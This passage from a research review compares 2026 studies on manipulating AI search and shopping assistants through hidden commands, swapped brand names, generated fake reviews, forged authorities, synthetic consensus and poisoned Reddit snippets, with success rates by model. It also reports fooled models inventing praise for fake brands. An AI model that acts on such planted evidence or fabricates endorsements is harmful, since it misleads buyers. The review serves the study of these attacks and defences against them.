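| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 of 44 | 2 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 44 | 2 of 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Eight other models together | 0 of 352 | 0 of 352 |
| All 13 models | 2 of 572 (0.3%) | 14 of 572 (2.4%) |

Commands succeeded on at most one of 44 questions (2.3%) for any model, while false "facts" succeeded on eight (18.2%) for Gemini 3 Flash. The result needs repeating because this is the largest gap among 13 models and the others add little support, although a gap of eight to one would be unlikely by chance if Gemini 3 Flash were the only model tested. The result fits the warning by Nestaas and colleagues, because a model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages may still treat the pages' claims as true.

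Chen and colleagues also tried a claim that appeared in the search result's preview but not on the page itself, which succeeded in 7 of 572 cases. Visible false evidence succeeded far more often, at average rates of 14% to 37% depending on the type, so a manipulator now seems to have little reason to hide anything.

Models' defences have very likely improved, but the fall from 59.4% in 2024 to 2.3% or less in 2026 is not a reliable measure of how much. The 2024 figure includes a baseline of 34.0%, so the command itself added only about 25 points. The two experiments also used different engines, questions and command wording, and neither tested the other's models.

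Zero successes in 44 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6.6%, even if the questions are independent. To rule out a rate above 1%, a tester would need about 300 independent trials without a success. A useful test for the projector would give the model the same false sentence as a hidden command, as a hidden statement and as visible text. SearchGEO did not include the visible version, so it can't show whether hiding a false statement makes a model more or less likely to accept it.

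### Where the route is still open

Plain hidden commands almost never worked on the 13 models in SearchGEO, at least when nobody had tailored them to a particular model. However, attackers can adjust their text until it works. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026) cites research in which such adaptive attacks broke defences against indirect prompt injection in AI agents. SearchGEO also connected the models to a research agent, whereas a consumer product may strip hidden text before the model sees it or use a weaker model than the one tested.

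Less is known about optimised strings, which SearchGEO did not include. They worked in roughly a third of CORE's trials on 2025 models, and a shop can easily filter out the crudest of them. The most exposed system is probably a small shop's own assistant running an open model, because an attacker can download the same model and optimise strings against it directly. If that shop lets sellers write their own listings, the attacker doesn't need to get a page retrieved from the open web.

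On the open web, manipulators must first get their page into the model's context. They may use ordinary SEO or prohibited "black-hat" methods, such as keyword stuffing and networks of artificial links. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines how well AI search engines resist the black-hat methods. If a manipulated page reaches the context in 20% of answers and its command then works 2.3% of the time, fewer than one answer in 200 changes. At CORE's 80% success rate, about one in six would change. The readable, invented review is therefore far more dangerous than the command, provided that it works as well on current engines as it did on a fixed list.

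## Testing fake reviews and invented products

Fake reviews can praise products that don't exist. After a Chinese television programme exposed firms that plant such reviews, Luo and Chen built the FORGE benchmark to measure how often language models recommend a brand the researchers invented.

### Swapping one name

The researchers began with 225 products, fifteen in each of fifteen categories. Most are types of product or service, such as screen protectors, running shoes or barbecue restaurants in Shenzhen. For each one, they wrote a question in Chinese asking for the five best, sent it to a commercial search service in April 2026, and kept the first ten readable pages in their original order.

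A person then chose the brand each page mainly promoted, after a language model suggested candidates and a rule-based program added more. In the main test, one invented name replaced those brands on the top three pages. The question about screen protectors, for instance, came with three pages about "Langyu" and seven unchanged pages about real brands.

Choosing the main brand takes judgment. A second reviewer rechecked 300 pages and picked exactly the same brand on 75.3% of them. But categories with more disagreement did not have higher fooled rates, so the disagreement probably didn't inflate the results.

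Twelve models read the ten pages and answered each question once. Unlike the agents in SearchGEO, they could not search further. The overall fooled rate was 42.7% across 2,700 answers. Luo and Chen also ran a smaller English test with ten new products in each of three categories (smartphones, skincare and restaurants). The last two columns compare its results with those for the matching Chinese categories.

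| Model | All 15 categories, Chinese | Three categories, Chinese | Three categories, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 22% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 44% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 44% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 47% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 56% | 60% |
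| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 67% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 56% | 50% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 71% | 80% |
| Ministral-3R | 73.8% | 80% | 73% |

A model's ranking in Chinese poorly predicts its ranking in English. Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest to fool in Chinese but only average in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from the middle to last. Each English figure is based on 30 answers, so small differences mean little, but a rise of 38 or 40 points is too large to be due to chance. A team choosing a model for its resistance to fake products should test it in the language its customers use.

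Luo and Chen also write that the larger model in a family is often the more vulnerable one, but only the two Gemini models clearly fit this pattern. Claude Opus did slightly better than the smaller Claude Sonnet, and the smallest of the three Qwen models did worse than the other two.

When an invented brand appeared in the recommendations, it ranked first 57% of the time and in the top three 84% of the time. A buyer who reads only the first few suggestions would therefore still see most of the fakes that appeared.

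### What the surrounding review contributes

The swap changes only the name, so the rest of the review or product listing is genuine, including the details, price and praise. A careful shopper would find nothing wrong except an unfamiliar brand, and honest new brands are unfamiliar too. The main test therefore shows that models accept an unknown name backed by good evidence, but not whether they would recognise a made-up review.

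The swap also takes a page of support away from the real brand, so the invented one gains partly because a competitor has lost support. It would help to repeat the test with the name of a real but obscure brand. If models recommended that brand just as often, the fooled rate would mostly measure how readily they recommend unfamiliar brands. An engine that rejected every unfamiliar name would score very well on FORGE, but it would also exclude honest startups like those in Sharma's study.

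Two other versions of the attack used promotional text written by a language model. One added a short paragraph to each of the top three pages and left the real brands in place. The other replaced the whole text of each page with a generated review. These tests covered five products per category, which gave 75 answers per model.

| Change to the top three pages | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
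|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the brand name | 38% | 19% | 35% | 47% |
| Add a promotional paragraph | 25% | 0% | 68% | 7% |
| Replace the page with a generated review | 78% | 69% | 99% | 24% |

The generated reviews worked better than the swap on all twelve models except Claude Sonnet, so the deception did not need a genuine review. However, the generated pages kept the search rank and web domain of the pages they replaced, which a seller would have to earn or borrow.

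Adding a paragraph is closer to what someone can do on a forum, where other people's posts stay up. It was less effective on average, possibly because real brands were still on the page. But the added paragraph also mentioned the invented name fewer times than the other versions did, and Luo and Chen say they can't separate the two explanations.

### Why restaurants are easier to fake than phones

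The fooled rate was 81.7% for dining and about 60% for both personal services and dietary supplements. Phones and computers had the lowest rate, at 22.8%, followed by home appliances at 30.0%. Luo and Chen attribute these differences to the information models already have from training. Training data includes a great deal about the main phone brands and probably very little about bakeries in Shenzhen, so a model has less information that could contradict claims about an invented bakery.

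To test the explanation, they asked six open-weights models (models that anyone can download) for five recommendations per product without giving them any pages, and measured the models' agreement by the Jaccard similarity of their lists. In categories where the models agreed more on real brands, they tended to recommend the invented one less often, with a correlation of −0.65 between agreement and the fooled rate across the fifteen categories.

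A correlation of −0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation between categories. With only fifteen categories, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.2 to −0.9.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because models tend to name the same brands wherever a market has only a few. Search results also repeat brands more in such a market. Ten pages about phones or computers promoted 6.8 different brands on average, while ten pages about dining promoted 9.1. A leading phone brand may therefore have several pages promoting it, while most restaurants have one. An invented name on three pages would then look like the most widely recommended restaurant, even to a model that knew nothing about restaurants and just counted pages.

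Luo and Chen's figures give this second explanation some support. For the four models they could analyse, the fooled rate had an average correlation of 0.69 with the number of real brands in a category's pages, and a weaker correlation of −0.57 with how well a model's own suggestions matched those of other models.

The English results are also hard to explain by the models' product knowledge alone. Google's models presumably have at least as much information about phones sold in the United States as about those sold in China. Yet Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand for 7% of the Chinese phone and computer questions and 70% of the English ones. The products and pages differed, so the comparison isn't decisive.

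### How much a famous name protects

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) put ten skincare products directly into the question instead of using web pages. One product was from a well-known brand such as CeraVe, and nine were from invented brands. All ten had the same price, ingredients, star rating and number of reviews. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the real brand in all 670 trials. This is much clearer evidence that models' familiarity with a brand affects their choices, because nothing else in the list could explain the result.

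The protection was often weak, though. An invented brand rated just 0.1 stars higher won 64% of the time on average. The rate was 92% for GPT-4o-mini and 83% for Gemini, but only 22% for Claude. Chu and Hou conclude that an advantage of 0.075 stars is enough to overcome a famous name. They estimated that figure by drawing a line between their results for no advantage and for 0.1 stars. It doesn't apply to Claude, which chose the invented brand at most 42.5% of the time at any rating advantage they tested.

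Fake reviews change a product's star rating. Invented customer testimonials also helped the unknown brand, which won 51% of trials when they were added and all the specifications were equal again. Its win rate ranged from 7% for Claude to 81% for Gemini.

The famous name seems to act mainly as a tiebreaker. In another experiment, one invented brand claimed fake scientific evidence for its product, and the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands did the same, the claim no longer set any of them apart, and the real brand's share recovered to 94%.

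Invented brands without such claims received no recommendations in 1,414 trials, and Chu and Hou also conclude from this that brands which hold back become invisible. But the same brands had received no recommendations when no brand made the claims either, so the experiment doesn't show that holding back reduced their recommendations.

Most makers of star projectors are little known, so a FORGE-style test on them would probably give results closer to those for dining than to those for phones.

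### Reasoning, and reputations that nobody reported

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Luo and Chen could switch this reasoning off in two models, and both recommended the invented brand more often with it on. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the invented brand for 56.9% of the 225 products with reasoning and 38.7% without. GLM-4.6V-Flash did so for 80.4% with reasoning and 71.6% without.

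The sizes of these effects are less certain than they look. In the main test, which apparently used the same settings with reasoning on, the two models had rates of 45.8% and 73.3%. The rates with reasoning off were only 7 and 2 points lower than those. Reasoning probably did make Qwen easier to fool, but the evidence for GLM is weaker, and tests of two small models can't show whether reasoning has the same effect on large commercial ones.

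The open-weights models typically wrote about 8,000 characters of reasoning when they noticed the invented brand and rejected it, compared with about 1,400 when they recommended it. Luo and Chen take this as a sign that only sustained scrutiny catches the fake. But some of the gap may come from differences between the models. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about five times as much reasoning as GLM and was also fooled less often, so pooling their answers makes long reasoning look protective even if it had no effect within either model. Longer reasoning is also more likely to mention the brand's name simply because it contains more text.

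Fooled answers often contained praise that the model had made up. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that Langyu was often recommended in technical communities and had survived repeated drop tests, but none of the three altered pages contained either claim. Phrases suggesting popularity or a good reputation were 1.5 to 11 times as common in fooled answers as in the others. Part of that difference could come from the mix of products, since fooled answers were more often about restaurants, which people tend to recommend by reputation. Still, the Langyu example shows that a buyer may read about satisfied users whom no one had mentioned.

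### How many pages a manipulator needs

The main test altered three pages at once. Luo and Chen also tested the six open-weights models on the 45 digital products with only one altered page, placed at the top of the list. The invented brand appeared in 27% of answers from each of the two most vulnerable models and in 2% (one answer out of 45) from each of the two most resistant. The average over all six was 13%.

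When the altered page was anywhere from second to tenth, the average fell to between 1% and 4%. GLM was still at 13% with the page in third place, so a low position didn't protect every model. Adding more pages, starting from the top, raised the rate considerably:

| Altered pages out of ten | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2–27% |
| 2 | 25% | 7–49% |
| 3 | 36% | 16–64% |
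| 5 | 50% | 27–78% |
| 7 | 61% | 36–91% |
| 10 | 78% | 44–100% |

Three pages together fooled the models in 36% of cases, about twice the rate their separate effects would suggest. Alone, the pages in first, second and third place fooled the models in about 13%, 2% and 4% of cases. If the pages had worked independently, the three together would have succeeded in about 18% of cases.

These figures may be higher for other kinds of product. Digital products were the hardest group to fake in the main test, and the one-page test did not include restaurants, where a single page might have a much larger effect.

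Because the top position is important, it matters who can write there. Luo and Chen classified the pages they had collected and found that user-generated content held the first position for 52.4% of the questions, compared with about a quarter in second and third place and 18.7% further down. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the top three pages was user-generated. They counted every unclassified site as commercial, so the true shares may be higher.

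A seller could post a fake review on a top-ranked forum page, but most platforms would only let the seller add a comment below everyone else's. The name swap and the generated review both assume more control over the page than that.

### One thread, many questions

Buyers can research a product with a deep-research agent, which splits a question into many searches and writes a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often lead back to the same few community pages. Running many searches may therefore reduce the effect of one false comment less than expected.

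The reason is that searches on one topic have a lot in common. An agent asked about dating apps for divorced men over 50 might search for prices, safety and success rates separately, but a popular thread about dating after divorce is relevant to all of those searches. Each extra search is another chance to find it. Suppose the thread has a 20% chance of appearing in each search, and the agent runs five independent searches (invented figures). It then reaches the agent with probability

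1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or about two times in three. In the actual study, one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all eleven versions of a question comparing a Roomba with a Dyson.

The researchers tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions covering 11 topics. All three used Google results and had GPT-4o-mini write the report. User-generated content made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the pages they retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit.

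For each topic, Zhang and colleagues first recorded which community page an agent retrieved most often. They then ran the questions through a search proxy. The proxy added a sentence of about 13 words recommending an invented product or service, but only when the search returned that page.

| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | Received the altered page | Named the product, if it received the page | Named the product, all reports |
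|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The planted name therefore appeared in 38% to 51% of the reports whose agent had received the altered page, and in 22% to 37% of all reports. The study's abstract gives the higher range without making clear that it excludes reports whose agent never received the page. The agent that read most widely was also the most likely to come across the planted text, as the calculation above predicts.

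These results count any mention of the product, a looser standard than a place in FORGE's lists of recommendations. One report about cancelling an internet contract said only that some customers had turned to the invented service. Others were more favorable, and one called an invented dating app the top choice.

The placement of the 13 words also contributed to their effect. The agents received only a search snippet of about 25 words for each Reddit page, so the planted sentence made up roughly a third of the text they saw from that page. In real use, they would see the sentence only if the search engine chose the new comment for its snippet.

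Zhang and colleagues ran a second test with complete Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. The invented name appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports whose agent had received an altered thread, or 18% to 31% of all reports. The attack still worked within much longer genuine text, but it used ten times as many added words as the first test and altered more pages. They did not test whether 13 words would be enough in a full thread.

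Some topics were much easier to manipulate than others. In the snippet test, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in every STORM report whose agent had received the altered page, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency. Most topics had only 11 or 22 questions, so the rates are imprecise, but the pattern resembles the difference between restaurants and phones in FORGE.

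They added a test on medical supplements after moderators complained about real spam. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a biohacking forum believe peptide sellers post there to influence chatbots. For the test, they planted a made-up customer experience with a nonexistent compound in the snippets Co-STORM used to answer 460 questions adapted from similar forums. Co-STORM received the planted text in 21.5% of runs and named the compound in 10%. This rate was lower than in the main test, mainly because the questions were more varied. When Co-STORM received the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, nearly as often as in the main test.

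For the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google, Zhang and colleagues could only count the sources cited in finished reports. They did not attack these agents because the searches run on the companies' servers, where outsiders can't alter the results, so a test would have meant posting false claims on real websites. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%).

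A licence to use Reddit's content doesn't seem to explain that difference, since both companies have one. Google pays $60 million a year and OpenAI an estimated $70 million, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. An agent may read far more community posts than it cites, so OpenAI's low count doesn't rule out an effect. Both companies could run the same experiment on their own agents without publishing anything online, because they can change the search results before the agent reads them.

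## Testing forged authority and false agreement between sources

The maker of the humming projector could invent a testing institute that certifies the motor as silent. It could also publish a review, a forum thread and a news item that all call the motor silent and seem to come from different people, a method called synthetic consensus. SearchGEO, the test by Chen and colleagues in which hidden commands almost never worked, also measured how well such forgeries work in visible text.

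### What the researchers planted

SearchGEO's 44 questions, eleven in each of its four fields, are requests for things like supplements for type 2 diabetes, investment funds, help for tenants or a password manager. Each question has a reference answer, checked against authorities such as the American Diabetes Association, and an invented product or service that the planted pages promote.

In the forged authority test, one planted page ranked first among the ten search results and posed as an institution's study, an expert's Reddit thread or a practitioner's article. In the consensus test, three planted pages of different types ranked in the first three places, with different authors and no references to one another. The citation chain test also used three pages, with a review that cited the forged authority and a forum post that cited both.

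GPT-5.4-mini wrote the pages, with instructions to keep the background facts true and lie only about the target. People then removed signs that the pages shared an author, such as repeated phrases, reused names and clustered publication dates. The pages therefore resemble the work of a careful manipulator, and a careless one might be less successful.

A model might also be better at recognising text that it wrote itself. To check this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages, and GPT-5.4-mini resisted the rewritten pages just as well. They did not repeat the check on a model that the original pages had fooled.

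### Results by model and topic

| Model | Forged authority | Consensus | Citation chain | All six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 20.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% | 14.4% |
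| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

No model recommended a target in 572 runs without planted pages, after the researchers corrected one mistake by the judge model. The planted pages therefore almost certainly caused the successes in the table.

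The last column understates the danger of visible forgeries, because half of its conditions used hidden text or false previews, which rarely worked. For the three visible types alone, the average success rate is 25.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target 55.3% of the time. None of the 132 visible attacks on Claude Sonnet succeeded, but the true rate could still be up to about 2% if the attacks are independent, and higher if they aren't.

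The citation chain did at least as well as consensus on every model except Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Out of 44 questions, it did worse by three on Gemini 3 Flash and by one on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these exceptions may be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they endorse an unfamiliar name. That is plausible, but they didn't test a forged authority alongside two pages that don't cite it, so the benefit could come from the authority, the citations or both.

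The topic made a large difference too.

| Field | Forged authority | Consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2.1% | 10.5% | 18.2% |
| Health | 7.0% | 8.4% | 23.1% |
| Law | 23.8% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Consumer IT | 23.8% | 38.5% | 65.7% |

In consumer IT, the field closest to ordinary shopping, the citation chain worked about two-thirds of the time. Each field had only eleven questions, so a different selection could change the rates considerably.

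Resistance in these four fields also didn't always carry over to a newer kind of product. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues used synthetic consensus to promote invented skills, which are add-ons that an AI agent can install. Only 0.8% of the main attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini, but it accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases. The newer and larger GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16. Claude Sonnet accepted none, though it also rejected some legitimate products. The GPT models searched so little that the researchers think they rely heavily on what they learned in training. If so, they would have little protection when nothing in their training contradicts the forgery, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

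### Answers that shift without a recommendation

An attack can change an answer without getting the target recommended. Chen and colleagues call this a silent shift, and they count one when the answer doesn't recommend the target but the output shift, introduced earlier, is at least 0.3.

On the scale behind that measure, 0.25 means the answer mentions the target neutrally, as something some users discuss, and 0.5 means it presents the target as a serious option with reservations. The judge counts even a hedged recommendation as a success, so silent shifts should mostly be neutral mentions or cases where good advice has become weaker. For an unknown projector, a neutral mention next to established brands already has some value.

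| Planted evidence | Recommended the target | Shifted silently | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority | 14.2% | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| Consensus | 24.8% | 6.6% | 31.5% |
| Citation chain | 37.2% | 9.4% | 46.7% |

These are shares of all attacks. Among failed attacks alone, the silent shifts make up 9.6%, 8.8% and 15.0%. The background rate among failed attacks with hidden text or false previews is about 2.6%, so most of the shifts in the table are probably real.

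The result for Claude Sonnet is less clear. Its answers shifted silently in 8 of 264 cases, or 3.0%, which is hardly more than that background rate, so those eight cases don't establish that the model was giving way.

### Why agreement persuades

A sensible reader should give more weight to a claim when three strangers make it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a buyer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the projector's motor is silent, or odds of 1 to 4. An honest reviewer calls a silent motor silent 80% of the time and a humming motor silent 20% of the time, perhaps because the room was noisy. One review that calls the motor silent then multiplies the buyer's odds by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.

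If three reviewers tested their projectors separately, their mistakes are unrelated and the factors multiply:

¼ × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

The odds are now 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the motor is silent.

Now suppose that one honest buyer wrote all three reviews. The second and third were certain to agree with the first whether or not the motor hums, so each multiplies the odds by 1. The total factor is 4, and the chance is 50%. If the seller wrote all three, even the first review provides no evidence because the seller would have written it either way, so the chance stays at 20%.

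The text of the reviews could be identical in all three cases, so a buyer or an engine usually has to allow for not knowing who wrote them. Say there is a 90% chance that the reviews are independent and a 10% chance that they all come from the seller. The factor is then

(0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1) = 0.561 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 5.2

and the chance that the motor is silent is only 57%. A one-in-ten suspicion of fraud thus removes most of what the second and third reviews added.

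More agreement can even lower the chance. Ten out of ten favourable reviews would give a chance of just 33% under the same assumptions, because ten honest reviewers would rarely all agree, while a seller can easily arrange ten favourable reviews.

### How models count copies

Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages in tests of Gemini 3 Flash. The consensus attack's success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same forged institutional page two or three times barely changed the success rate. The model evidently did not just count pages, and it was right to ignore the copies. But it treated the distinct pages as independent sources, even though they also had a single author.

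On this model, a single page from the consensus set also did no worse than the single forged authority (39% against 27%, a gap that could be chance). We therefore see no sign here that fake credentials help a page that has no other pages backing it up.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that some models give extra weight to copies. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

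| Evidence for the lie | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
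| Three wordings from three outlets, with a note that they are one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Copies from a single outlet had no clear effect on Llama or Gemini Pro, which fits the SearchGEO result. But when the same text appeared under three outlets' names, the two small models accepted far more lies. A manipulator who posts one review on three websites might therefore gain nothing with some engines and a great deal with others. The finding that repetition adds nothing on Gemini 3 Flash may not hold for other engines.

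The notes in the last two rows give the models the information that the buyer in the calculation above lacked. Gemini Pro used it well for identical copies and partly for reworded ones, whereas the small models hardly reacted. These are older models judging claims about people, so the percentages won't transfer to product recommendations in current engines. But the same conditions would make a good test for projector reviews: one review, three copies, three rewrites, and three rewrites that openly share an author.

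*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) reports a similar weakness in 13 open-weight models. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information could reverse that preference. A manipulator who can't convincingly forge an institutional source may therefore be able to repeat a claim instead.

Much copying on the web is innocent. Metales and colleagues looked for near-identical text in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or licensed content. An engine designed to discount copies would also often have trouble finding them. The study's detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had reworded.

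Synthetic consensus is harder still because one author can write three different texts that share only a false claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping evidence by source before the model reads it, so that extra copies carry no extra weight. This relies on labels that identify the common source, which a dishonest seller won't supply.

The citation chain should be the easier case, since its pages visibly depend on one another. By the calculation above, two pages that only repeat the forged institute's finding should add almost nothing. Yet the average success rate rose from 14.2% for a forged authority alone to 37.2% for the chain. Some of the increase may come from other product claims on the two extra pages, but the rest suggests that many models treat a citation as confirmation.

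### Why Claude did so well in one test and so badly in another

In FORGE, the test in which Luo and Chen swapped a real brand's name for a fake one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an invented brand in 49.8% of its answers. It recommended no invented products in SearchGEO. Gemini 3 Flash showed the reverse pattern, with the lowest rate of twelve models in FORGE and the highest of thirteen in SearchGEO. Four models appear in both studies, and the consensus attack is the fairest comparison because both tests then alter the top three results.

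| Model | FORGE, swapped name, Chinese | FORGE, generated reviews, Chinese | FORGE, swapped name, English | SearchGEO, consensus, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 24% | 47% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 85% | 50% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 99% | 87% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 56% | 60% | 72.7% |

The amount of altered text explains a good part of the reversal. FORGE changes only the name on genuine pages, while SearchGEO's pages are entirely invented. Luo and Chen tested this explanation by replacing whole pages with generated reviews, keeping the products, language, topic and scoring the same. Across the 75 products, Claude's rate fell from 47% to 24% and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 19% to 56%.

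Why they did so is still uncertain. Luo and Chen suspect that Claude filters out text with a synthetic style. In SearchGEO, Claude often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. That would be hard to do with a genuine review in which only the name was false.

Language also seems to matter. In English, with swapped names, Claude and DeepSeek had lower rates than both Gemini models, as they did in SearchGEO. This evidence is weaker because the English test was small and used different products. Nobody has yet tested generated reviews in English, which would come closest to SearchGEO's conditions.

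Differences in topic explain some, but not all, of the remaining gap for Claude. Claude recommended the invented name for all 15 of FORGE's Chinese questions about restaurants, a topic SearchGEO doesn't cover. Claude was fooled 3 times out of 15 on FORGE's questions about phones and computers, compared with 0 out of 11 on SearchGEO's consumer IT questions under the consensus attack. With so few questions, chance alone could produce that difference.

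The results on supplements are harder to reconcile. Claude was fooled on 10 of FORGE's 15 supplement questions but on none of SearchGEO's 11 health questions. Only some of the SearchGEO questions were about supplements, and its planted pages could make strong medical claims, such as that a product was clinically proven to manage blood sugar. FORGE's pages kept the genuine page's claims. Claude may be stricter about medical claims than about unfamiliar names, but no experiment has tested the two separately.

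The models could also search again in SearchGEO but not in FORGE. This probably isn't what protected Claude in SearchGEO. Claude searched 2.3 times per question on average, less than Gemini 3 Flash at 2.7. Only about one question in eight led Claude to a search outside the stored results, in which the planted pages could turn up again. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, at 4.9 times per question, but resisted manipulation less well than GPT-5.4-mini, which searched 1.4 times.

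A later benchmark gives better evidence that searching can help. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents product questions and a collection of 72,039 genuine pages and 770 false ones. The agents saw only titles and dates at first and chose which pages to open, over up to ten rounds. They resisted invented brands substantially better this way than when they received a fixed set of full pages.

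This supports the view that FORGE's fixed context makes models look easier to fool than they would be with a search tool. But Bi and colleagues counted an agent as exposed even if it had seen the fake brand only in a title, so some of the improvement may come from agents reading less of the false text rather than checking it. Searching also didn't make the agents better at recognising false evidence.

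Bi and colleagues presented each false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, inside a natural-looking guide or review, and with invented ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback. The agents became worse at recognising the false evidence as its apparent support grew. The number of false pages was the same at every level, so the decline must have come from the presentation. SearchGEO had shown only that a greater number of distinct sources persuades one model. This result covers ten agents and shows that support invented within a page is also a concern.

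The two studies also define success differently, but that doesn't explain the reversal. FORGE counts any answer that includes the invented name, while SearchGEO uses a judge model to decide whether the answer recommends the target. If FORGE counted only answers that rank the invented name first, Claude's rate would fall to 30% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 5%. That would narrow the gap for Claude but leave the two models in the same order.

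The form of the question could matter more than the scoring. FORGE asks for five products, and a model that has to name five may include one it would never recommend on its own. Luo and Chen varied the wording of their instructions and questions on two small models, and the fooled rate changed by at most about five points. But they always asked for a list, so the effect of that request is still unknown.

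A fairly cheap experiment could settle most of this. It could put 60 English product questions to the four shared models, once with swapped names and once with generated reviews, each with further searching on and off. The tester could score each of the 960 answers by both definitions of success. Running every test twice, asking for five products and then for one, would double the number of answers.

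### Whether rank matters

In FORGE, a single altered page rarely worked unless it was at the top of the list, but Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of rank. Their consensus attack succeeded in 77.3% of cases with the planted pages at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. The success rate of the citation chain varied even less.

Both results may be right. The SearchGEO comparison moved three agreeing pages, while FORGE moved one unsupported page. A lone page at the bottom has to compete with nine others, but three agreeing pages may stand out wherever they are. The models also differed. FORGE measured the effect of rank on six open-weights models, and SearchGEO measured it on Gemini 3 Flash alone.

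SearchGEO could also have missed a moderate effect. With 44 questions per position, the standard error of the difference between two success rates near 70% is almost ten points, so the test would usually miss a true difference of eight points. Luo and Chen found an effect of about that size when they kept three altered pages in the list and moved user-generated pages to the end. The fooled rate on their six models fell from 50.4% to 42.1%.

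For the projector, a tester could place one false review and then three, each time at the top and at the bottom of the list. If position affects the summary when there is one false review but not when there are three, ranking honest pages higher will protect buyers from a single false review, but not from someone who can pay for three websites to publish them.

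## Judging reports of manipulation on live systems

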